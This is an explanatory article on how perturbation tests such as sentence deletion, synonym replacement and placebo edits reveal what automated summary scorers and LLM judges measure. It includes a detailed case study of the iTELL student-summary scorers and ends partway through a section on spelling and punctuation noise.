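# Sentence Removal and Word Substitution as Tests of What Automated Summary Scorers Measure

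## Automated summary scorers and what a change in score can show

An automated summary scorer is a program that takes a summary, usually along with the source text, and returns a number meant to reflect the summary's quality. Teachers and textbook platforms use these programs to grade students' summaries. AI developers use them to compare models and to check the summaries those models produce. These programs exist mainly because human graders are slow and expensive.

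Automated summary scorers usually give a score without reasons. A student who gets 6 out of 10 cannot tell whether missing content, short length or plain vocabulary lowered the score, and often the people who built the scorer cannot tell either. One way to find out is to make a small edit to the summary, such as deleting a sentence or replacing a word with a synonym, and score it again. Researchers call this kind of controlled edit a perturbation. The method takes little effort and needs no access to the scorer's inner workings, but its results are easy to overinterpret.

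### Four kinds of scorer

The oldest scorers still in wide use compare a summary with a reference summary, normally one that a person wrote for the same source. ROUGE counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The literature review *Text Generation* (2024) describes it as measuring recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the summary. A variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. BERTScore, which *Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026) tested alongside ROUGE, also compares the summary with the reference and not with the source, but it uses embeddings instead of exact matches. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its context, and the metric measures how similar the lists are. BERTScore can therefore give partial credit for a synonym that ROUGE would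 not count.

Factuality metrics score how well the source supports the summary's statements. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, sort them into four groups by method. The first generates questions and compares answers. The second uses a model of natural language inference, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another. The third uses models trained specifically to score pairs of source and summary, and the fourth prompts a large language model. Many of these metrics cannot process a whole book or court judgment at once, so long sources need an extra step. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, retrieved the source passages most similar to each summary sentence, scored the sentence against each passage, kept the highest score, and averaged these scores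 over all the sentences.

Developers fine-tune a general language model on human grades by training it further on graded texts until its output comes close to the grades. The scorers in the iTELL textbook platform work this way. *iScore* (Coscia, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) describes them as taking the source and the student's summary and returning one score for content and one for wording.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) defines an LLM judge as a language model that receives a text along with grading criteria or a rubric. The judge returns a grade, often with a written explanation. If it answers only in whole numbers, a perturbation test can miss a small effect. G-Eval, one of the methods reviewed in *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), instead weights each possible grade by the probability the model assigns to it and adds up the results, so its scores can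 move by fractions of a point. "LLM judge" describes a scorer's method and "factuality metric" describes what it rates, so a judge prompted to rate only support in the source is both.

### The basic test

Write f for the scorer, D for the source, S for the summary and S′ for the edited summary. The score change is

Δ = f(D, S′) − f(D, S)

and a negative value means that the edit lowered the score. Where the scorer needs a reference summary, the reference stays the same in both runs. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, applied this subtraction to automated essay scorers and then took the mean over all the essays in a test set, to get from one text to the scorer's typical behaviour.

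Suppose a newspaper reports on a bridge closure and a student summarizes the article:

> The council will close the Mill Street bridge in March. Inspectors found rust in two of its steel supports. Repairs should take six weeks.

An imaginary scorer gives this summary 7.0 out of 10. The summary gets 5.5 without its middle sentence, a score change of −1.5. It gets 7.4 with the middle sentence restored and "rust" replaced by "corrosion", a score change of +0.4 from the original.

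### Deciding beforehand what the score should do

Neither figure is evidence for or against the scorer until someone decides what that figure should have been. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes two forms this expectation can take. Both come from software engineering, where testers often know how two outputs should relate without knowing the correct value of either.

An invariance test uses an edit that should not change the output. For example, a program that rates the sentiment of messages to airlines should give the same rating when "Cuba" becomes "Canada". A directional test uses an edit that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a message, for instance, should not make the rating more positive. For summaries, the typical invariance test is a faithful paraphrase, and the typical directional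 test is deleting a key fact.

Whether an edit should change a score depends on what the scorer measures. Deleting the sentence about rust should lower a completeness score but not a factuality score, because the two remaining sentences are as well supported as before. A metric that averages over sentences may still change. If the rust sentence scores 0.6 for support and the other two score 0.9, deleting it raises the mean from 0.8 to 0.9. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an edit as harmless or harmful only relative to a grading criterion. The size of the edit is irrelevant, since a rewritten paragraph can keep its meaning and a two-word change can alter a claim.

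Researchers need to state how they expect the score to change before they run the test, because almost any result can be explained afterwards in the scorer's favor. If deleting a sentence lowers the score, they could say the scorer penalizes lost content, and if the score rises, they could say it rewards concision.

It also takes work to establish how an edit should affect the score. Chen and colleagues had three people label 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence in each pair had been edited, and they dropped any type of edit on which agreement fell below 0.75, a threshold set in advance. Two types that were supposed to be harmless, padding and elaboration, failed, partly because the language model writing the padding kept adding phrases like "as is well known", which assert something new.

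Both kinds of test are necessary, because a scorer that gave every text 7.0 would pass every invariance test. Ryan and colleagues therefore report two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of deliberately worsened texts that score below their originals, and stability is one minus the average size of the score change under edits such as synonym replacement. Sensitivity needs careful interpretation because it counts any drop, however small, so a scorer that produced random decimals would reach about 50%.

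A scorer's test results depend heavily on how hard the edits are to judge. *SLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for summaries of computer incident logs, tested its two LLM judges on altered versions of 90 reference summaries. Rephrasings scored 0.99 on average, and versions with a different meaning scored 0.17. These averages are close to ideal, but the researchers checked only ten of the rephrasings by hand. Chen and colleagues made much smaller edits to scientific claims, such as removing a hedge or widening the population a claim covers. Their seven judges kept the verdict on 94.5% of the edits that should not have affected it, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have. The two studies also used different judges, so the edits may not explain all of the difference in results.

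### Three claims that a score change may seem to support

People draw at least three conclusions from a result like the −1.5 above:

1. The score depends on this passage in this text.
2. The scorer uses a general property of texts, such as topic coverage, length or rare vocabulary.
3. That property is what the scorer ought to measure.

The first two claims are about reliance, meaning that the score depends on some part or property of the text. The last is about validity, meaning that the scorer responds to the quality it is supposed to measure.

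The drop is fairly direct evidence that the score depends on the sentence about rust, provided that the scorer gives the same text the same score twice. But this is a narrow finding. If the last sentence had read "Repairs to the rusted supports should take six weeks", the same deletion might not have lowered the score, because the summary would still have mentioned the rust. Shapley values address this problem by averaging a sentence's contribution over all the orders in which the sentences could be added.

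The drop in score does not show that the scorer rewards coverage. The deleted sentence gave the reason for the closure, but it also made up 9 of the summary's 24 words and named the damage that "repairs" refers back to. A program that only counted words would also have given the shorter version a lower score. The synonym raises the same difficulty. "Corrosion" is rarer and longer than "rust", and it may be the word the newspaper used, in which case the extra 0.4 could come from overlap with the source. Telling these explanations apart requires further edits that vary one property at a time, on many summaries.

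If those further edits show that the scorer rewards rare words, running it again cannot settle whether it should. Wang and colleagues compared the rubrics of several major English tests and found that all of them give credit for a broad vocabulary, so the extra 0.4 may be deserved on a language exam. In a reading comprehension exercise, it rewards something other than comprehension. Coverage is not always the right target either. Cachola and colleagues argue that a summary's value depends on who reads it and why. For example, a driver who wants to know when the bridge closes loses nothing if the sentence about rust is removed, but an engineer loses the main point.

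### Why agreement with human grades does not settle the matter

Researchers usually validate a scorer by showing that its scores track human ones. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes this as the typical way to assess LLM judges, whether through correlation with quality ratings or agreement with people's preferences. Ryan and colleagues call it criterion validity and distinguish it from construct validity, which is whether a metric captures the underlying quality at all. A scorer can have high criterion validity but low construct validity if it uses features that merely accompany quality in the texts being scored.

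An early example is Project Essay Grade, an essay scoring system from 1966 that relied on surface indicators such as word frequency and essay length. Its scores still correlated with human raters' scores about as well as the raters' scores did with each other, according to *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026). Although better essays are often longer, padding an essay does not improve it.

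Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, found the same pattern in two factuality metrics, FactCC and DAE. They compared the metrics' scores with human ratings and with density, the average length of the stretches that a summary copies from its source. Summaries that copy more tend to be more accurate, but a true summary and a false one can have the same density. FactCC correlated at 0.36 with the human ratings and 0.59 with density, and DAE at 0.38 and 0.76.

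A further comparison makes it more likely that the metrics rely on copying, which correlation alone does not prove. When Durmus and colleagues used DAE to pick the more faithful of two summarization systems, it was right for about 80% of all pairs. Its accuracy was only 38% among systems that were all faithful and copied little, where density was of little help. Density's own accuracy fell from 81% to 40%.

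Direct edits can also expose the gap. On essays from the TOEFL English test, Wang and colleagues measured agreement with human raters by quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Three fine-tuned BERT-type models reached about 0.74, against 0.41 for GPT-3.5 and 0.38 for GPT-4, both prompted without examples. The researchers then shuffled all the sentences in each essay, which should lower scores under any rubric that rewards organization. On a five-point scale, the fine-tuned models' scores fell by 0.01 to 0.06, GPT-3.5's by 0.42, and GPT-4's by 0.29. These are older models and the texts are essays, but the result shows that a scorer can agree closely with human raters and still hardly respond to something on the rubric.

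The human labels can be part of the problem. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on public sets of preference labels, using only surface features such as length and punctuation. On the four sets of paired responses, the predictors picked the preferred response 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure came from a set of human votes. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether their account of such labels is incomplete or whether people partly base their preferences on length. If people do, a scorer that rewards length will agree with them, and that agreement is not evidence that the scorer measures anything else.

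A single overall correlation also doesn't show which quality a scorer tracks. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) found in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* that human scores for criteria such as fluency and coverage often correlate only weakly with each other. They therefore wrote edits that each target one criterion and asked people how much each edit should change the score.

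### GO FIGURE, an early list of conditions

One of the first formal attempts to say what a valid factuality metric must do treated agreement with people as one requirement among five. Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, write the metric as M(D, S) and set these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Boundedness | Scores fall between those of a clearly bad and a clearly good summary |
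| Sensitivity | Scores track how factual the summary is |
| Robustness | Sensitivity holds across types of factual error |
| Generality | The other conditions hold across subject areas |
| Human correlation | Scores correlate with human judgments of factuality |

Gabriel and colleagues tested sensitivity by inserting one, two or three factual errors into reference summaries and checking whether the average score fell as the number of errors rose. They used a random summary from the same collection for the lower bound and the unaltered reference for the upper bound. Some standard metrics failed this test. On one-sentence BBC news summaries, ROUGE-L rose slightly as they added more errors other than wrong names and entities. In their example sentence about Scotland's renewable energy output, replacing "increased" with "decreased" reverses the meaning but does not change the ROUGE-L score.

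The work is now mainly of historical interest. It predates LLM judges, and its list doesn't use "robustness" in the sense that is usual today. None of the five conditions requires a score to stay the same under a harmless paraphrase. Mujahid and colleagues later tested six newer factuality metrics for this stability, using seven kinds of edit that preserve the facts, including synonym replacement. Every metric showed some sensitivity to the edits.

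One result in GO FIGURE is relevant to any test that uses artificial edits. BERTScore fell steadily as Gabriel and colleagues inserted more errors into reference summaries of dialogues. But for model-written dialogue summaries, whose errors came from the model itself, the correlation between BERTScore and the level of error was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

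## A worked case: testing the scorers of student summaries in iTELL

iTELL, short for Intelligent Texts for Enhanced Lifelong Learning, turns a textbook chapter into a web page and asks the reader to summarize each section. Two fine-tuned language models originally scored the summaries. Coscia and colleagues built iScore, a program that makes hundreds of small edits to a summary and shows how each one changes the score, for the engineers who train these models.

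The study follows the scorers from the edits to a retrained model. Readers can also check parts of it, because *Formative Feedback on Student-Authored Summaries in Intelligent Textbooks Using Large Language Models* (Morris, Crossley and colleagues, 2024) includes the rubric, statistics on the training data and several further tests of the same scorers.

### How the scorers arrive at a number

The training data came from 4,690 summaries of 101 short texts on subjects such as diabetes and computer viruses. High school students, undergraduates and other adults wrote the summaries, which averaged 75 words. Two expert raters graded each one on six criteria: main idea, details, cohesion, objective language, paraphrasing, and "language beyond the source", which covers the range of vocabulary and grammar. They also graded length, but the researchers left it out of the scores because it did not fit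 with the other criteria.

The researchers used principal component analysis to reduce the criteria to two scores, because training a separate model for every criterion would have taken more computing power and a single model for all of them would have been less accurate. The analysis finds weighted sums of the criteria that keep as much of the variation between summaries as possible. The two scores are Content, which combines main idea, details, cohesion and objective language, and Wording, which combines paraphrasing and language beyond the source.

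They then converted both scores to z-scores:

z = (component score − mean) / standard deviation

Before conversion, Content scores had a mean of 8.00 and a standard deviation of 2.04, so a summary that scored 8.00 gets a z-score of 0 and one that scored 10.04 gets 1. Content z-scores in the training data ran from about −3.5 to 1.5. Based on the raters' grades, a summary copied word for word from an article about sunbathing gets −1.05, and an original summary of the same article gets 0.41.

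Both scorers are versions of Longformer, a language model designed for long texts. It can take in up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the summary and its source both fit. The researchers trained one copy to predict Content and another to predict Wording.

### Four automatic edits

The synonym edit replaces each word in the summary, except function words such as "the", with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. Each synonym produces a new version of the summary, which is then scored. The edit inserts the dictionary form, so "repaired" can become "fix" instead of "fixed", and many of the substitutes do not suit the context.

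Two other edits mask parts of the summary one at a time, one by sentence and the other by token. Coscia and colleagues treat the resulting score change as a proxy for the importance of the masked part. They call the edit "masking" when they describe the tool and "removal" when they report results, although a scorer may give a different score when a sentence is masked than when it is deleted.

The last edit corrects the spelling of the whole summary in one of three ways. The first looks up each word separately and keeps capitals and punctuation. The second can repair errors that span several words but loses capitals and punctuation. The third splits words that have run together and ignores punctuation. The second and third methods therefore change more than spelling. One of the engineers found that removing punctuation lowers scores sharply, so a lower score after either method would not show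 that the scorer prefers misspelled words.

iScore displays the results on the summary itself, underlining each edited part in a color that represents the score change. The user can choose a scale from red for a drop to blue for a rise, or a purple scale that shows only the size of the change. Pointing at an underlined part brings up the exact figure. With the synonym edit, each original word takes the color of the largest change that any of its synonyms caused. This makes words with many synonyms look more influential than they may be, because they have more chances to produce a large change.

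### What turned up

Three learning engineers, who build and test educational software, used iScore for a month and then gave interviews of one to two hours each. All three had helped design the tool. The paper also includes a usage scenario, a story about an engineer who tries to trick the scorers with plagiarized summaries. The scenario is meant to illustrate the tool, so its results are weaker evidence than the interviews.

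| Edit or change | Reported effect | Where it appears | Figures given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the first sentence | Some scores fell by nearly 90% | Interviews; the scenario also has a "dramatic" drop | A percentage without a starting score |
| Removing punctuation | Content and Wording both fell sharply | Interviews | None |
| Using more complex synonyms | Content generally rose | Scenario | None |
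| Using synonyms absent from the source | Wording tended to fall | Scenario | None |
| Retraining with a different attention setting | Content r² rose from 0.79 to 0.82 | Case study of one engineer | Two values of r² |

The engineers helped design iScore. This does not affect how much a score falls after a given edit, but it may have affected which results were reported, because the engineers chose which summaries to try and which results to bring up in an interview. Coscia and colleagues do not say how many summaries showed each pattern, and they ran no significance tests on the score changes. One engineer complained of constant noise in these changes, and the engineers asked for statistical tests in a future version.

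The engineer who reported the punctuation effect first noticed that the models' last layers gave punctuation marks a lot of weight. He had not expected this and wondered whether it mattered for teaching. The rubric gives some reason for Wording to fall, since language beyond the source includes grammar. It gives less reason for Content to fall, although a summary without full stops is harder to follow and might lose marks for cohesion. A text with no punctuation may also be unlike most of the summaries in the training data. If so, the drop is weak evidence of how the scorer treats a student who forgets a few commas.

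The rubric doesn't support the engineer's view in the scenario that the link between complex words and higher Content scores is a good thing. It credits vocabulary as part of Wording, under language beyond the source, so a true synonym should leave Content unchanged and a more advanced one might raise Wording. In the scenario, Content rises and Wording falls. Unsuitable substitutes from WordNet could explain the fall in Wording, but they explain the rise in Content poorly. A likelier explanation for that rise is that the better summaries in the training data also used richer vocabulary, and the model learned to associate the two.

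In the scenario, the fictional engineer also edits a plagiarized summary by hand. Reordering its sentences raises both scores slightly, though they stay below average. Paraphrasing the sentences in their original order raises both scores further, Content more than Wording. Combining the two edits raises Content again but lowers Wording. The engineer worries that students could pass by running the source through a paraphrasing tool, and decides to add paraphrased summaries to the training data.

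### Ninety percent of what?

The 90% figure is the study's most striking result, but it is hard to interpret. Percentages make sense for quantities with a true zero, such as weight, whereas a z-score of 0 only means that a summary is average.

Coscia and colleagues illustrate their display with a summary whose Content score is 0.682. The table shows what losing 90% of the score would mean for this summary and two others, though they do not say that this summary lost that much. The last column gives the change on the scale used before the scores were converted to z-scores.

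| Original z-score | z-score after losing 90% | Change in standard deviations | Change on the original Content scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.682 | 0.068 | −0.61 | −13% |
| 0.100 | 0.010 | −0.09 | −2% |
| −0.500 | −0.050 | +0.45 | +13% |

A drop of 0.61 standard deviations takes a summary from well above average to about average, while a drop of 0.09 hardly matters. For a summary that starts below average, "losing 90%" of the score would be an improvement. The percentages in the last column are no more meaningful than the 90%, because the original scale is a weighted sum and also has no natural zero. Reporting score changes in standard deviations would have avoided the problem.

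The size of the drop also affects whether a student would notice it. According to Morris and colleagues, iTELL shows students written feedback instead of numbers, and encourages them to reread the section and rewrite the summary if a score is below a threshold. A drop of 0.61 could easily move a summary below that threshold, while a drop of 0.09 would do so only if the summary was already close to it.

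### How one engineer improved the Content scorer

The change that improved the scorer came from a different part of iScore, which displays the model's attention weights. In each layer, a language model updates the numbers that represent a token by mixing in information from other tokens, and the attention weights determine how much each token contributes.

In many models, every token can draw on every other token, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Longformer reduces the computation by limiting most tokens to a window of their neighbors. A few tokens can have global attention instead and exchange information with the entire text. By default, the only one is the classification token, a special token placed before the first word. The model calculates the score from this token's final numbers.

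One of the engineers noticed that the attention weights in the Content model's last layers decreased with distance from whichever token he selected. He had expected words in the source to attend to the whole summary, even from far away. When he moved a slider through the text, he saw that only the classification token had global attention. He retrained the model with global attention on every token of the summary, and its r² rose from 0.79 to 0.82.

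Here r² is the share of the variation in human scores that the model accounts for. The unexplained share fell from 21% to 18%. Coscia and colleagues call this gain three percentage points of accuracy, but it does not mean the model graded three more summaries in every hundred correctly.

None of the four edits led to this change, although all three engineers found the display of edits the most useful feature for building trust in a model. The attention display helped because it showed a default setting that the engineer had overlooked. The diagnosis is fairly solid because it does not depend on the disputed idea that attention weights explain a score. The engineer could also have found the setting in Longformer's documentation.

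The edits provided a check on the models after retraining. Coscia and colleagues report that the first-sentence effect was weaker, but they do not say by how much.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from global attention. Morris and colleagues write that they shortened the window from 512 to 256 tokens at the same time, to save computing power. The two versions may also have learned to predict slightly different things. The LEAR Lab at Vanderbilt University, the research group behind iTELL, published a description page with each model. The page for an earlier version, *Content Model*, lists main idea, details and cohesion as the parts of Content. The page for the retrained version, LEAR Lab's *Content Model*, adds paraphrasing, which both papers place under Wording.

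These pages may contain mistakes. The earlier page gives an r² of 0.66, which *Using Large Language Models to Provide Formative Feedback in Intelligent Textbooks* (2023) reports for Wording, not Content. But if the definition of Content did change, 0.79 and 0.82 are not directly comparable.

The engineers suggested that the first sentence mattered so much because the classification token comes right before it. Longformer's design gives this explanation only limited support, because the classification token already had global attention in the original model and could attend to the last sentence as directly as to the first. A typical 75-word summary was also short enough for all its words to attend to one another.

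Retraining made more difference to the connection between summary and source. A 512-token window reaches about 256 tokens in each direction, so a word in a typical summary could draw directly on only about the first half of a typical source. Global attention let it draw on the whole source. The original model may have relied on the summary's first sentence because it could not compare the rest with the source well enough, but neither paper tests this.

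### Whether the first sentence deserves its weight

A simpler explanation for the drop is that the first sentence of a summary often states the main idea, so a good scorer should lower the score when that sentence is removed. The engineer who reported the effect recognized that topic sentences could be important, but thought that "it may not be the way the model is operating."

The rubric published by Morris and colleagues supports this explanation more strongly than the interviews do. A summary can get 3 or 4 points for its main idea only if it has a topic sentence. It gets 2 if its main idea is linked to the central topic but no topic sentence brings the ideas together. Deleting the only topic sentence from an excellent summary should therefore lower its score on this criterion by about two points.

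Losing those two points would lower the Content score by an estimated 0.67 standard deviations. The highest Content score of any summary in the training data was 10.96 before conversion to z-scores. If that summary received 4 points on each of the four Content criteria, and the criteria count equally, each point is worth 10.96 / 16, or 0.685, and two points are worth 1.37. Dividing 1.37 by the standard deviation of 2.04 gives 0.67.

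This is slightly more than the 0.61 that a summary would lose if its score fell 90% from 0.682. The real weights may well differ, and deleting the sentence could also lower the summary's scores for details and cohesion. Still, a drop that sounds like a malfunction as a percentage may be about what a human rater would take off.

The weaker effect after retraining suggests the opposite. If the retrained model agrees better with the raters and also depends less on the first sentence, the original model probably deducted too many points when that sentence was missing. Without figures for the two drops in score, this is only suggestive.

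A better test would separate the first sentence's content from its position, since the rubric requires a topic sentence but does not say it must come first. An engineer could move the topic sentence to the end of the summary, or delete first sentences that do not state the main idea, and compare the score changes. A large drop after either edit would suggest that the scorer depends on position, because under the rubric scores should fall mainly when the main idea is lost. Having raters grade the edited summaries would help even more, since their scores would show how large the drop should be.

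### Changing the source and the writers

Morris and colleagues did not edit the summaries, but some of their tests also help show what the scorers measure. In one, they compared Longformer with RoBERTa, a related model that takes in only 512 tokens, so it saw the summary without its source. Both models scored summaries of 15 texts that the researchers had kept out of the training data. Longformer's scores explained 82% of the variation in Content scores, and RoBERTa's explained 67%.

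A model can therefore predict most of the variation in Content without seeing the text that students summarized. RoBERTa could not check the details or the main idea against that text, so it must have used features of the summaries themselves, perhaps including how organized and detailed they seemed. The Longformer scorer could rely on the same features, but the comparison does not prove that it does.

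Another test kept the summary the same and changed the source. The researchers took the 94 section summaries printed in an economics textbook and scored each one twice, once with the correct section and once with a different section from the same book. They stated in advance that an accurate model should score the correct pairs higher. The correct pairs did score higher, by an average of 1.56 standard deviations for Content and 0.94 for Wording.

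The Content scores for the mismatched pairs were still surprisingly high, averaging only about half a standard deviation below the mean of the training data even though each summary described the wrong section. This may be partly because Content includes cohesion and objective language, which do not depend on the source. With the same equal weights as before, a summary that scores 1 on both main idea and details but 4 on both cohesion and objective language would have a z-score of −0.56. The scores may therefore be consistent with the rubric, but a moderately low Content score cannot distinguish a mediocre summary from a well-written summary of something else.

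The researchers also recruited 60 people online, who wrote 113 summaries of sections from the economics textbook. The scorers agreed much less with human raters on these summaries. The correlation for Content was 0.70, compared with 0.91 on the original test set, and the correlation for Wording was 0.29.

This is partly because the new raters, who had the original rubric but not the original training procedure, agreed with each other less than the first raters had. Even so, the result makes the synonym finding harder to interpret. If Wording scores are so weakly related to human grades on new material, we can learn little from a small change in a score about whether a substitute word made the summary better or worse.

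### What iTELL uses now

Both Longformer scorers were still part of iTELL in spring 2024, when students in an introductory computing course used it. *Using Intelligent Texts in a Computer Science Classroom*, by Crossley, Choi and colleagues, describes automatic checks that ran before the scorers. A summary had to be in English, contain 50 to 200 words and avoid inappropriate language. iTELL also measured how many three-word sequences the summary shared with the source and how closely it matched the source's topic.

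These checks limit what a test of the scorer alone can show about students' experience. The plagiarized summaries in the iScore scenario would probably have failed the copying check and never reached the scorers. The topic check should also catch many summaries of the wrong section. If a student deleted a sentence from a 55-word summary, iTELL might reject the shorter version for its length.

By July 2025 the description of the system had changed. In *AI Enhanced Intelligent Texts and Learning Gains*, Crossley, Choi and colleagues write that a single language model scores the content of summaries that pass the checks. They do not mention a separate Wording scorer or explain the change, though the weak results for Wording on new summaries would be a good reason to drop it.

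The LEAR Lab has also published a newer Content scorer based on a different language model, ModernBERT. According to its description page, *modernbert-content*, the lab trained it on a very large synthetic dataset before fine-tuning it on the human grades. Its mean squared error of 0.17 corresponds to an r² of about 0.83, because the scores are z-scores with a variance of about 1. This r² is almost the same as the retrained Longformer's. The page has no information on whether iTELL uses this model.

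*Vanderbilt Peabody College empowers workplace education through AI text learning tool* (Somers, 2026) reports that the developers now want to sell iTELL as a tool for workplace training. Employers could compare individual and company-wide learning outcomes, so scoring errors could affect how a company judges its staff as well as the feedback students receive.

The first-sentence and punctuation effects were found in Longformer models from 2024 or earlier, and a scorer built on ModernBERT may not show them. This would be fairly easy to test with iScore, because its code is public and Coscia and colleagues designed it to work with any model of this general type that takes two texts joined by a separator token. The new scorer receives the summary and its source in that format.

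## Telling a real change in score from chance

The iTELL engineers asked for statistical tests to go with the score changes that iScore displays. These tests must account for two sources of noise. An LLM judge may give the same summary different scores on different runs, and scoring the unedited summary several times shows how much the scores vary. A fine-tuned scorer normally gives the same summary the same score every time, but that score can shift after an edit as trivial as an extra space. Repeated scoring cannot reveal this, so the tester also needs to score some trivial edits for comparison.

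### Scoring the same text again

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight models label summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their sources, and ran each model three times with the same prompt. They measured each model's agreement across its runs with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models scored 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79, all below the 0.8 that researchers usually regard as good.

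Much of this variation comes from sampling, since a language model normally picks each word at random from a weighted list. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared temperatures of 0.7 and 0 on student essays. The higher setting accounted for between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending on the judge, and only one judge gave the same scores on every run at zero.

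Setting the temperature to zero also makes a judge's scores look more certain than they are. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that a majority vote over three sampled runs matched human labels better than a single run without sampling, by 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If repeated scores of one text have a standard deviation of s, and the original and the edited version each get k runs, the standard error of the score change is

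s × √(2/k)

An 80% chance of detecting a change of size d at the usual 5% threshold requires about k = 16s²/d² runs of each version. In Sunkavalli's data, s was about 43 points on a 1,000-point scale at a temperature of 0.7, so detecting a 20-point change in one essay would take about 75 runs of each version.

Sunkavalli also found that one or two runs gave dependable scores. The essays themselves differed by a standard deviation of about 120 points, so noise of 43 points did little to hide the differences between them, but it can easily hide the effect of changing one word.

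Scoring the original and edited versions of 75 summaries once each is usually a better use of the budget than scoring both versions of one summary 75 times. The average change contains no more run-to-run noise, and it also shows whether the effect extends beyond one text. The same version of the judge must score the original and edited summaries, because comparing new scores with saved ones could make a model update look like an effect of the edit. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6, the average essay score fell by 133 points.

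Random variation makes an average score change less precise, but the increases and decreases tend to cancel out. In a count of changed verdicts, every accidental change adds to the total. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models 50 times which answer was better in each of 29 pairs. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so this was a hard test, but if 13% of such verdicts changed after an edit, the changes might be due to chance alone. Yagubyan estimated that a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

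### JudgeSense and the cost of rewording a prompt

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items from datasets with human labels. Each judge received every item four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one. For example, "Is this statement factually correct?" became "Is the following statement accurate?" To remove this kind of accidental disagreement from their results, the researchers subtracted the disagreement between identical prompts from the disagreement between the two wordings.

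| Task | Items | Possible answers | Extra disagreement from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 250 | 1 to 5 | 18.1 percentage points |
| Factual accuracy of a statement | 250 | Yes or no | 5.7 |
| Better of two responses | 130 | A or B | 4.5 |
| More relevant of two passages | 250 | A or B | 3.4 |

Models from the same company share training data and methods, so Bellibatlu and colleagues did not count them as independent evidence. With that adjustment, only the results for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above 2 points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful. They chose this threshold after seeing the first judge's results. They withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark, which tested three judges from a single company, and no longer support its conclusion that the task matters more than the choice of judge.

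Subtracting the agreement on reworded prompts from the agreement on repeats can also make an erratic judge look stable. On coherence, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same rating on every repeat but on only 66.8% of the reworded prompts, a difference of 33.2 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less consistent on both measures, at 67.0% of repeats and 61.6% of reworded prompts, yet the difference was only 5.4 points. Its ratings already varied so much between repeats that rewording could not make them much less consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret a result when a judge gives the same rating on fewer than 90% of repeats. DeepSeek's ratings varied even though they had set the temperature to zero, so that setting does not guarantee repeatable ratings.

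JudgeSense's figures show that the instruction must stay identical when the summary changes. They also give a reason to repeat an important test with a second wording of the instruction, in case the effect depends on the first. They don't show how a score responds to a deleted sentence or a synonym, because JudgeSense edits only the judge's prompt. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) used the same kind of subtraction in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, when they reworded the policies that safety judges apply.

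### Placebo edits

The edits in an invariance test can also serve as placebos, which the tester can compare with the real edit.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the changes after the gender swap can't be taken as evidence of gender bias.

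They then reanalyzed an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. They matched each edit with a paraphrase that changed about the same share of the text, and the original edit had a significantly larger effect in only 5 of 120 tests. At an uncorrected 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six such results. The method can still detect real effects, since it showed clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

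Fine-tuned scorers need placebos at least as much as LLM judges do. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score chatbot answers and are closely related to fine-tuned summary scorers. The edits included adding spaces around punctuation, paraphrasing and introducing typos. One reward model with standard training preferred the better of two chat answers 93.6% of the time before the edits and 78.3% after them. Some of the edits were meant to confuse the models, but paraphrasing alone lowered that rate by 5.0 percentage points.

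A paraphrase can serve as a placebo for a factuality metric, but not for iTELL's Wording scorer, which rewards paraphrasing. Layout edits are safer placebos. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) uses blank lines, extra spaces and indentation. These edits are too slight to fully control for deleting a sentence, which also shortens the summary, so deletion tests also need controls that delete a random sentence.

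A simple test for one summary compares the score change from the real edit with the changes from 19 placebo edits of similar size. If the real edit affects the score no differently from a placebo, it has a 1 in 20 chance of causing the largest of the 20 changes. Suppose the largest placebo change in the bridge summary's score is 0.5. The drop of 1.5 after deleting the sentence about rust is then larger than any placebo change, but the rise of 0.4 from using "corrosion" is not.

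### Spelling and punctuation noise can push verdicts one way

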